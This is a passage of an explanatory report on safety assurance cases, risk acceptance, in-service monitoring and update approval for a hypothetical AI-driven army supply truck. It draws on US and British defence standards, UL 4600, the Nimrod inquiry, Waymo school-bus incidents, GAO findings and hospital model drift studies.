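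A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most one person in 1,000." Evidence for it might be a test in which the detector missed none of 2,995 test dummies. The argument is the reason that evidence supports the claim. In this case, testers chose the encounters at random from the mix on real routes, and no encounter affected the next. If every dummy had been standing in daylight, the test report would still be accurate, but the argument would fail because the encounters would not represent that mix.

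### The truck's case in outline

The top claim might read: "Inside its operating envelope, the truck will deliver supplies without exposing people to more risk than the army has agreed to accept, for as long as it is in service." Five subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways the truck can hurt someone | Hazard analyses, including the scenario of the kneeling soldier | Nobody can show that the analysts thought of everything |
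| The detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and one in 500 in each listed condition | Tests on encounters the supplier has never seen; counts of the training data | Real routes may have a different mix of people and weather |
| The scanner stops the truck for 99 percent of the people the detector misses | Tests of the scanner on people whom the detector did miss | Dust can blind both sensors |
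| The truck recognizes the edge of its operating envelope and stops there | Track tests; the trial with soldiers | Soldiers may override the limit |
| The other claims stay true after fielding | Plans and contract terms for monitoring and updates | A plan is only a promise |

The claim about the scanner is the weakest part of the argument, because testers can support it only with cases where the detector has missed someone, and those are rare. The claim may also be wrong. With the blinding dust considered earlier, the scanner catches only about 94 percent of the people the detector misses, and the trucks hit an average of 0.12 people a year instead of 0.02.

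Testing the detector on another 10,000 dummies in clear air would not strengthen the case. The army has to fit a dust sensor, or tighten the operating envelope and show that the truck stays within the new limit.

### A framework proposed for US defense

MIL-STD-882E has programs rate and accept hazards one at a time and does not require a single argument about the whole system. In April 2025, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Defense Department's AI office, proposed such an argument in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*.

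A single assurance case is meant to catch risks that separate reviews miss. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, so neither group notices that someone could fool the robot's camera with a specially designed patch. On the truck, such a patch on a jacket might make the detector ignore the person wearing it. A single case has to address that possibility, and it can also save the supplier from repeating tests for different offices.

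The top claim in the assurance case is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim covers usefulness as well as safety, so a truck that never left the depot would not meet it, even though it would cause no collisions.

The work has three phases. During preparation, the program office describes the need and the system, defines the claims, and decides what evidence would support them and how reviewers will accept the case. Next, testers assess the system and engineers fix the problems the tests reveal, repeating the cycle until the reviewers accept the top claim. After fielding, the office monitors the system, controls its versions, and reassesses it at intervals and after major changes.

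The best feature of this plan is deciding what evidence to require before seeing the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad test. But the framework sets no acceptable level of risk, prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles. A program office could define an easy claim and prove it. If the cycle repeats until reviewers agree, a developer may also learn to satisfy them without making the truck safer. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the framework.

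### British safety cases

British defense suppliers have written safety cases for decades. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes how the January 2005 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes and had suppliers justify their systems with explicit arguments and evidence. The current version is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), published as Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1, Issue 8. It also applies to off-the-shelf products, although each contract can tailor the standard's requirements.

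The supplier provides the argument, but only "accountable persons" can judge whether the risk is acceptable. One is accountable for the purchase and another for the system's use. The person accountable for use may need a separate safety case if the use differs from what the person accountable for the purchase assumed. For example, if a commander sends the trucks through a refugee camp, where they meet 50 people an hour instead of two, the expected number of strikes per hour rises 25-fold, even when the detector and scanner work as well as before.

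British policy also has a different test for acceptable risk. The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. It may accept a tolerable risk only once that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The dust sensor shows what that test adds. It would cut the expected number of people hit from 0.12 to 0.03 a year, or by

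0.09 × 15 = 1.35

people over the life of the fleet. If a sensor costs $5,000 per truck, the army pays $200,000, or about $150,000 for each person spared. That is nowhere near grossly disproportionate, so a British buyer would have to fit it. MIL-STD-882E also directs programs to reduce risk, within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, but a program office short of money would find it easier to leave the sensor out.

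The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for suppliers to report on the case at the main business decision and before user trials, acceptance, production and entry into service. The case must show, among other things, that the safety requirements are valid and have been met, and that the people in key roles were competent. Showing that the requirements are valid is particularly useful for the truck, which could drive into the kneeling soldier even if its detector met every requirement.

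Another policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds duties for AI. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, teams must include AI-specific risks in the wider safety case and monitor performance within the operating envelope. Suppliers must provide assurance for their AI products, including where the data came from. In a separate note on the ministry's guide for suppliers, Burges Salmon points out that the ministry wants evidence about the whole system, so performance figures for the model alone will not be enough.

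Britain's military aviation regulator is more cautious about how much a safety case can establish. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that AI may create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case, and that it could not yet prescribe an answer without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the rest of the system, such as the truck's scanner.

### What UL 4600 adds

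The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the same idea to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and plans for keeping the case valid after release. Its long lists of topics are its main advantage over the more general British standard. Developers have to consider matters such as dirty sensors and people who behave or dress unusually, and they must either address each required topic or justify leaving it out.

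| Approach | What someone must produce | Who judges it | How much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Rated hazards with verified controls | An official whose rank depends on the rating | What that official signs for |
| Framework by Kapusta and colleagues | An assurance case for safety, security and usefulness | Reviewers named in the program's own plan | What the program's claims define |
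| Defence Standard 00-056 | A safety case | The ministry's accountable persons | Tolerable, and as low as reasonably practicable |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for an autonomous vehicle | An independent assessor checks it against the standard | What the developer defines and defends |

None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a person detector. The army should use UL 4600's lists to look for gaps in the supplier's assurance case, then apply the British cost test to each remaining risk. No American rule prevents the army from using that test.

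### When a case becomes paperwork

A supplier who has to show that a truck is safe will look for evidence that it is safe. Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has criticized safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had done much of the work on the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

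The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. The case did not deal with the fire risk that probably destroyed the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

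The same thing could easily happen in a truck program. If the supplier's detector has been used on warehouse vehicles for five years without an accident, everyone has a reason to skim the section of the assurance case that covers dust.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a good case includes the doubts about it. Each entry in the last column of the truck's table should have an owner and a deadline, and nobody should close it without new evidence. The summary should start with the number of doubts still open. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, includes a topic paper on bias in its *Assurance Case Guidance*.

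The other reply is to have someone independent challenge the case. Under the British standard, the ministry, not the supplier, appoints the independent safety auditor, who needs access to the evidence behind the case. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The army should pay its reviewers to write the opposing case, which argues that the truck will hit someone and explains how. It could also test the reviewers by planting five errors in a copy of the case. If they find only two, they are probably missing many of the real errors.

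Haddon-Cave himself did not want to abolish safety cases. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

### Who signs for the truck

The assurance case gives the official two estimates of the residual risk, which depend on how often the detector and scanner fail together. In the US risk matrix, both are High:

| Design and assumption | People hit per truck over its life | Probability level | Risk |
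|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, failures independent | 0.0075 | Occasional | High |
| Scanner, with 5% of misses in blinding dust | 0.045 | Probable | High |
| Same dust, with a dust sensor added | 0.011 | Probable | High |
| Level the army would need for a lower rating | Below 0.001 | Remote | Serious |

The Army's acquisition executive must therefore sign the risk acceptance, and a user representative of equal rank must concur. The trial with soldiers exposes people to the same hazard, so the Army also needs an acceptance decision before the trial, though that decision can cover the trial alone.

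The rating is High in all three cases, so the executive can't use it to decide whether to sign. The summary should also include both estimates, the evidence for the scanner's catch rate, the cost of the dust sensor and the number of open doubts.

The executive can refuse, ask for changes, or accept the risk with conditions. Conditions are tempting because they are cheap, but the ministry's 2024 procedure lists questions that can expose a weak one. Suppose the executive signs on condition that the trucks do not drive in heavy dust:

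- **How will the people who need to know find out?** A soldier who joins the unit next year will not have read the acceptance memo.
- **How will the army enforce it?** Without a dust sensor, someone has to judge the dust by eye.
- **Does it create a new hazard?** Another vehicle could run into a truck that has parked on the road in a dust storm.
- **Does it interact with other limits?** A truck that also may not drive after dark could spend the night outside the base.

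By the time the army has answered these questions, the sensor may look like the cheaper option.

### Comparison with crewed trucks

A high risk may still be lower than the risk people face now. Suppose army records show that crewed trucks on similar routes hit one person per 200,000 hours of driving, or 0.1 people a year over the fleet's 20,000 annual hours. The unmanned trucks would hit a fifth as many if their sensors fail independently, but slightly more than the crewed trucks if 5 percent of the misses happen in blinding dust. Decision-makers cannot rely on this comparison until someone measures the effect of dust.

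The crewed fleet's risk would also be High in the matrix, at

0.1 × 15 / 40 ≈ 0.04

people per truck over its life. This is a useful check on anyone who takes "High" to mean that no reasonable army would run such trucks.

The two figures differ in quality because the crewed rate could come from ten collisions in two million hours of real driving, while the unmanned rate comes from multiplying several estimates. The routes also have to match, because the record of crewed trucks on quiet depot roads is weak evidence of how soldiers would have driven through a village.

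The risk to drivers is the larger part of the comparison. If attacks and crashes kill one driver a year on these routes, removing the drivers saves far more lives than the difference between 0.02 and 0.12 strikes could take. However, the benefit goes to soldiers, while the added risk may fall on civilians who had no say. An official can reasonably accept that exchange but should state it openly in the acceptance memo.

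### Extra review for autonomous weapons

One signature and one concurrence are enough because the truck is not a weapon. If the army fitted it with a gun that could select and fire at targets without an operator's further involvement, the program would also come under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Under that directive, such a weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The officials consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and whether realistic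 tests support the design.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it lets the reviewers decide what "appropriate" means. It exempts some weapons from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The gun's builders would still have to rate its hazards and get someone to accept the risk, because the senior review adds to that process and does not replace it.

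### Is delay a risk or a safeguard?

The department's leaders now want less time spent on all these reviews. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, the Secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Under the strategy, the department must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and staff must approach risk trade-offs as if at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the Secretary as calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

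The department's own policy sets the rules on who accepts a high risk and on the review of autonomous weapons. The strategy doesn't mention these rules, but the board's authority may well extend to them.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it deploys. Its test office lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign an office to provide it or direct any money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because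 operators work around systems they don't trust.

The truck example shows that both sides have a point. If one driver a year dies in crewed trucks, a month's delay for testing would mean about 0.08 deaths. Without the test, the army could field a detector that misses one person in 50. Even with the scanner, and accounting for dust, the trucks would then hit about 2.4 people a year instead of 0.12. If the army took a year to notice the problem, a month's delay would be worth it if the chance of such a detector was above about 4 percent. If collisions revealed the problem after three months, the chance would have to be above about 15 percent.

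But the army doesn't need a month to catch a detector that bad. About 150 independent encounters without a miss would rule out such a detector with 95 percent confidence. After the earlier correction for runs, five trucks can finish the required 42 or so runs in a morning. The army could do this short test first, then send the trucks out on roads with few people, and open the busier routes when the longer test is complete. This would meet the demand for speed better than a waiver, although the short test would not cover dusty conditions.

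### What GAO found in ten defense uses

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how the Pentagon applies its own "responsible AI" policy, which has six tenets on subjects such as governance and requirements. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, and asked each about one use of AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) notes that some of the projects were weapons for recognizing targets or seeing through camouflage.

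EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the tenets. Four said their office had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. However, nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

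Four of the ten AI uses GAO surveyed had no matching requirements, but GAO cautions that its results do not generalize, so they cannot support an estimate of 40 percent for the whole department. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, the share of all uses with no matching requirements could plausibly be anywhere between 12 and 74 percent.

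The answers are also self-reported, and "no matching requirements" does not rule out safety requirements. A weapon could have a full hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E that nobody had linked to the tenets. The survey cannot show what the January strategy changed, because respondents answered between June and August 2025.

It does establish that the gaps exist and that a published policy had not reached every program. The rest of the report helps explain why. The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, which *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the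 staffing, and the department agreed to both.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A program office building an assurance case for such a model can test it and add a backup, but it cannot check the supplier's training data or explain why the model should work in untested conditions.

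## Monitoring the system in service

The truck's assurance case includes the claim that the detector will keep meeting its target for as long as the trucks are in service. The army can't test that claim in advance, and it can't repeat the track tests in service. Testers on the track could count the detector's misses because they knew where every dummy was, but nobody records where the people are on a supply route. Most misses would also look like uneventful driving in the truck's log, because even without a backup, only one in 20 would result in the truck hitting someone.

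### Signals from strongest to weakest

The army therefore has to infer the miss rate from other signals. A mishap is the clearest, but if dust blinds both sensors as often as estimated, the trucks hit someone only about once in eight years. A doubled miss rate would make that once in four years, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. One strike can still discredit an optimistic estimate. If the sensors failed independently and the trucks hit only 0.02 people a year, the chance of a strike in the first year would be 2 percent. Hospitals have a further problem, because staff typically report few mishaps involving medical devices, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out.

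Near misses are far more common than strikes. Whenever the scanner stops the truck for a person the detector did not report, the stop reveals a detector miss. At the target miss rate, this happens about 40 times a year, and the scanner stops the truck about another 2,000 times for things such as tall grass. Reviewing a year's stops at one minute each takes 34 hours. But this review cannot reveal people whom both sensors miss, and dust that blinds both sensors accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 expected strikes a year.

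Operator overrides are harder to interpret. A remote operator may press the stop button because the detector missed someone or out of general caution, and a falling override rate may only mean that operators have stopped paying attention. Operators can also be wrong. In January 2026 a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB. Anyone who treated the agent's answer as correct would have counted this as good driving. Investigators had video evidence of what happened, and the bus carried its own cameras.

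Reviewing a random sample is slow, but it is the only one of these methods that estimates the miss rate. The X-ray article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images that AI has called normal. The army's sample has to include ordinary driving as well as the hard stops that the truck records under the contract, because footage of hard stops mainly shows people whom a sensor noticed. Since a truck meets only two people an hour, reviewing one encounter in 20 means reviewing 1,000 hours of video a year. A larger model could search the footage first, but it might miss the same people the detector missed.

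Changes in the camera images and in the detector's confidence scores are the weakest signals, but a computer can track them without anyone knowing the right answers.

### How long a doubled miss rate stays hidden

Suppose the miss rate rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The army wants an 80 percent chance of noticing, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of encounters to review as

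*N* = ( ( *z*₁ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) )²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the old and new miss rates, *z*₁ = 1.645 sets the false alarms at 5 percent and *z*₂ = 0.842 sets the chance of noticing at 80 percent. For the truck,

*N* = ( ( 1.645 √(0.001 × 0.999) + 0.842 √(0.002 × 0.998) ) / 0.001 )² ≈ 8,030.

Over 8,030 encounters, the army expects eight misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it raises the alarm at 13. The fleet has that many encounters in about two and a half months, but if reviewers look at only one in 20, they need four years to review 8,030. In that time, trucks without a backup would hit eight more people than the army had accepted. Trucks with the scanner as a backup would hit about 0.5 more, allowing for dust.

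NIST considers this approximate formula valid when the expected count at the old rate is at least five. Correcting for small counts raises the total to about 9,030 encounters, and the total rises further if misses cluster.

The army can shorten the wait by counting late detections, which are more common than misses. Say the detector normally reports one person in 100 so late that the truck brakes with less than two meters to spare. The truck can measure that distance without a reviewer.

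| What the army counts | Encounters needed | If it counts every encounter | If it counts one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, rising from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 8,030 | 2.4 months | 4 years |
| Late detections, rising from 1 to 2 in 100 | 790 | 1 week | 5 months |
| Late detections, rising from 1 to 1.2 in 100 | 16,300 | 5 months | 8 years |

The one-week figure is based on the assumption that late detections double whenever misses do. That is plausible for a dirty lens, which makes everyone harder to see, but a new camouflage pattern might hide some people completely and leave the rest as visible as before. If late detections rise by only a fifth while misses double, counting late detections takes longer to reveal the change than counting misses. The army can use track data to check whether conditions with more misses also have more late detections.

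Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A new test every two and a half months makes about 75 over the trucks' 15 years, and with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the army should expect nearly four. Some hospital monitoring systems use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which suits continuous checking better, according to the overview in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. For the truck, a running total would go up by 1 with each miss and down by about 1/700 with each correct detection, but never below zero. The total tends to fall if the system misses one in 1,000 and to climb if it misses one in 500. The army would raise the alarm when the total crosses a limit, which it sets according to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

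### What a drift test can show

Dust lowers the contrast of an image, so a simple drift test could compare the contrast of recent images with that of images from the acceptance trials. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this in five steps:

1. Pick 500 images at random from the trials and measure the contrast of each.
2. Do the same with 500 images from last month's driving.
3. For every contrast level *x*, calculate the share of images below it in each set, F₁(*x*) and F₂(*x*).
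4. Find the largest gap between them, D = max |F₁(*x*) − F₂(*x*)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D is greater than 1.36 √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.086. Two sets of independent images from the same conditions would differ this much about 5 percent of the time.

If 20 percent of the trial images but 34 percent of the recent ones fall below some level, the gap is at least 0.14 and the alarm goes off. With 50 images in each set, the limit would be 0.27 and the army would probably miss the change. With 50,000, a gap of 0.01 would set off the alarm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that drift detection also depended heavily on sample size in experiments on chest X-rays from before and during the emergence of COVID-19.

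An alarm can go off when the detector has not got worse. If the army paints the hoods a lighter color, every image changes, but the detector may find people as well as before. The alarm can also miss a serious drop in performance. People are in view for only about 10 seconds an hour, so perhaps one or two of 500 random images contain a person. The army could issue a uniform that the detector hardly ever recognizes, and the contrast figures would not move at all. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* separates three questions that drift tests tend to confuse: whether the inputs have changed, whether the change affects anything the model uses, and whether performance has suffered.

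The army can apply the same test to the detector's confidence scores. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the general rule of comparing recent outputs with those from a reference period and raising an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. But a person whom the detector misses completely produces no box and therefore no score.

Researchers are working on tests that react only to harmful changes. One method, D3M, measures how much plausible versions of a model disagree about new inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) reports that the method worked on several image and healthcare datasets, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. The army could use such a test to decide which footage to review first.

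### Four hospital models that got worse without changing

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their settings. Kopanitsa measured ranking by the chance that a model rates a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are the right size. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

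| Model | Ranking score: before use, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The sepsis model's risk estimates were already inaccurate in the first six months, but a hospital that monitored only the model's ranking score would have seen almost no sign of this. The true outcomes also arrived late, after 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, were an earlier sign of trouble. Changes in patient demographics contributed little to the decline.

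Kopanitsa found these patterns in past records from a single organization. They are associations, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Some of the decline may even reflect success, because if doctors act on a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

The truck has similar signals that are easy to collect. The army should count the camera images that arrive late or not at all. If the driving computer waits for several images before it brakes, each lost image can delay braking by a tenth of a second, during which the truck travels 0.8 meters.

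### Indicators tied to the assurance case

A program office could collect dozens of such figures without knowing which ones matter. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses this by requiring safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the case. A figure such as "the camera misses 1 percent of people" therefore becomes an indicator only once someone has worked out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

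For the truck, the indicators might include:

| Claim or assumption | What the army measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in 1,000 | Misses in 8,030 reviewed encounters | 13 |
| The scanner catches 99 percent of those misses | People whom both sensors missed | 2 in a year |
| A truck meets two people an hour | Encounters per hour in each unit | 4, averaged over a week |
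| The trucks stay out of heavy dust | Hours driven with visibility below 50 meters | 1 a month for the fleet |

The scanner's indicator tests the weakest claim in the case. If the claim is true, the army has a 6 percent chance of reaching the threshold in a year. If 5 percent of misses happen in blinding dust, the chance is about 70 percent, but only if reviewers check every encounter. The encounter rate takes almost no effort to measure and would reveal a change of use, such as the route through a refugee camp.

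Some violations are visible only across the fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometers, where a single incident may be the one that the budget allows. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, chose a quicker reaction. Their method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

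*r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Their test case was a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. They then added uncertainty by hand because the test data might be poor. In operation, each period without violations raises the belief a little, and a violation lowers it immediately, by more than ordinary statistics would justify. That caution suits a safety function. However, the demonstration ran in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. The army using the truck would have to identify failures from scanner stops and reviewed footage.

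An indicator can also fail to give a warning when the claim it monitors is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second layer of indicators to monitor whether the first layer performs as expected. The army could do this by checking after every serious near miss whether any indicator had given a warning.

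### Robotaxis that drove past school buses

Waymo's problem with school buses began well before the Austin incident. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated it as being in the bus's way.

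Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rising rate of such events. A safety committee approved a fix on October 30, and all 3,067 vehicles had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Police or school authorities had issued 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions.

Media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, Waymo announced a recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it believed the fix was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

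The US regulator, NHTSA, now doubts that Waymo's fix was adequate. In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Later changes may have worked, though schools were closed for part of that time.

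Waymo's monitoring found the problem quickly. But the company did not start analyzing how dangerous the behavior was until the day it approved the fix, and before deciding on a recall, it compared its cars with human drivers who pass buses illegally. Because the company and the Texas authorities had not agreed on a threshold for suspending service, they had to argue about whether to suspend it while the cars were on the road.

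### Who gets the alarm and what they do

Such gaps are common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in three NIST workshops on monitoring in 2025 lacked trusted standards and were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, describes this problem in hospitals. Lugo and Davis found similar gaps in defense guidance.

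*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with retraining only after someone has found the cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds restriction and withdrawal as possible responses. The army could write such a scheme into the acceptance memo:

| Trigger | Who receives the alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 late detections in 790 encounters, or a drift alarm | Monitoring engineer in the program office | **Investigate:** review footage from the affected trucks within a week |
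| 13 misses in 8,030 encounters, or a unit meeting four people an hour | Program manager and unit commander | **Restrict:** limit speed to 15 kilometers an hour and close the busiest routes |
| Two people in a year whom both sensors missed | Program manager and the official who accepted the risk | **Fall back:** put drivers in the trucks |
| A truck hits someone inside the operating envelope | The official who accepted the risk | **Withdraw:** park the fleet until the official makes a new decision |

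Anyone in the chain should be able to impose a restriction, but only the official who accepted the risk should be able to lift one. False alarms cost money and may get people killed on a dangerous road, so the army should decide in advance which supplies may still move while the trucks are parked, and how.

### When data come back late or never

All these delays will be longer if the army's data arrives late or not at all. If the army collects recordings from a truck near the front only every three months, the alarm for a doubled miss rate may come more than five months after the change. If half the trucks never send anything, the wait for enough encounters doubles to nearly five months, even if the other half send their data promptly. The trucks that send nothing may also be the ones in the worst dust, in which case the figures will look better than they should.

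The truck can do some of the monitoring itself by counting encounters, late detections, scanner stops and lost images. These counts fit into a short message that it can send over a poor connection. The unit can also keep a copy of the thresholds, so that its commander can restrict the trucks without waiting for the program office.

If the footage that shows the failure is secret, the supplier's engineers may not be allowed to see it. The army then needs reviewers with security clearances. To show the supplier what went wrong, it could recreate the scene on a track with dummies and share those images. Rao and colleagues list monitoring on isolated, secure networks among the questions that workshop participants raised, and there is no standard method for it.

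The army also needs a rule for trucks that stop sending data. If a truck has sent none for 30 days, its top speed could drop automatically to 15 kilometers an hour unless a named officer lifts the limit in writing. This would give units a reason to send the data.

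## Approving retraining and other updates

When monitoring shows that the detector misses more people than it used to, the army can temporarily slow the trucks or put drivers in them, but the lasting fix is usually to retrain the detector. The official who accepted the truck's risk did so for one set of weights, and the track tests, scanner measurements and trial with soldiers apply only to that set. Each new version therefore starts with less evidence about it than the one it replaces. The army can keep the old version and its evidence, but that evidence may come from conditions in which the trucks no longer operate.

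The army can freeze the model, approve every change separately, approve a limited plan of changes in advance, or let the model learn in operation within verified limits.

### Freezing the model or approving every version

A frozen detector is the easiest to defend, because the detector on the truck is the one that testers examined. The drawback is drift. Suppose the miss rate rises each year by a fifth of its original value as uniforms, vehicles and routes change. With the scanner fitted, and allowing for blinding dust, the army expected the trucks to hit 0.12 people a year, or 1.8 over 15 years. If strikes rise in step with misses, the total becomes

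0.12 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.4 + … + 3.8) ≈ 4.3.

Freezing the model still makes sense on a fenced depot road where little changes, or if the army is willing to narrow the operating envelope whenever conditions differ from those it tested.

If the army approves every version separately, an official sees new evidence each time. This is right for large changes but slow for small ones. A common type of US medical device review often takes 60 to 120 days, according to *PCCPs* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. A supplier that retrains every quarter could finish its next version before the regulator had decided on the previous one.

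Strict reapproval can also discourage manufacturers from updating their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that in the European Union, the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose model never changes.

### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed scheme for the third option. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

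FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which would work for the truck as follows:

| Part | What it contains | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether every device gets them | Retrain on images of new uniforms, at most twice a year, for all 40 trucks |
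| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance | At most one miss in 1,000 encounters, and one in 500 in each listed condition |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | Whether the scanner still catches the people whom the new version misses |

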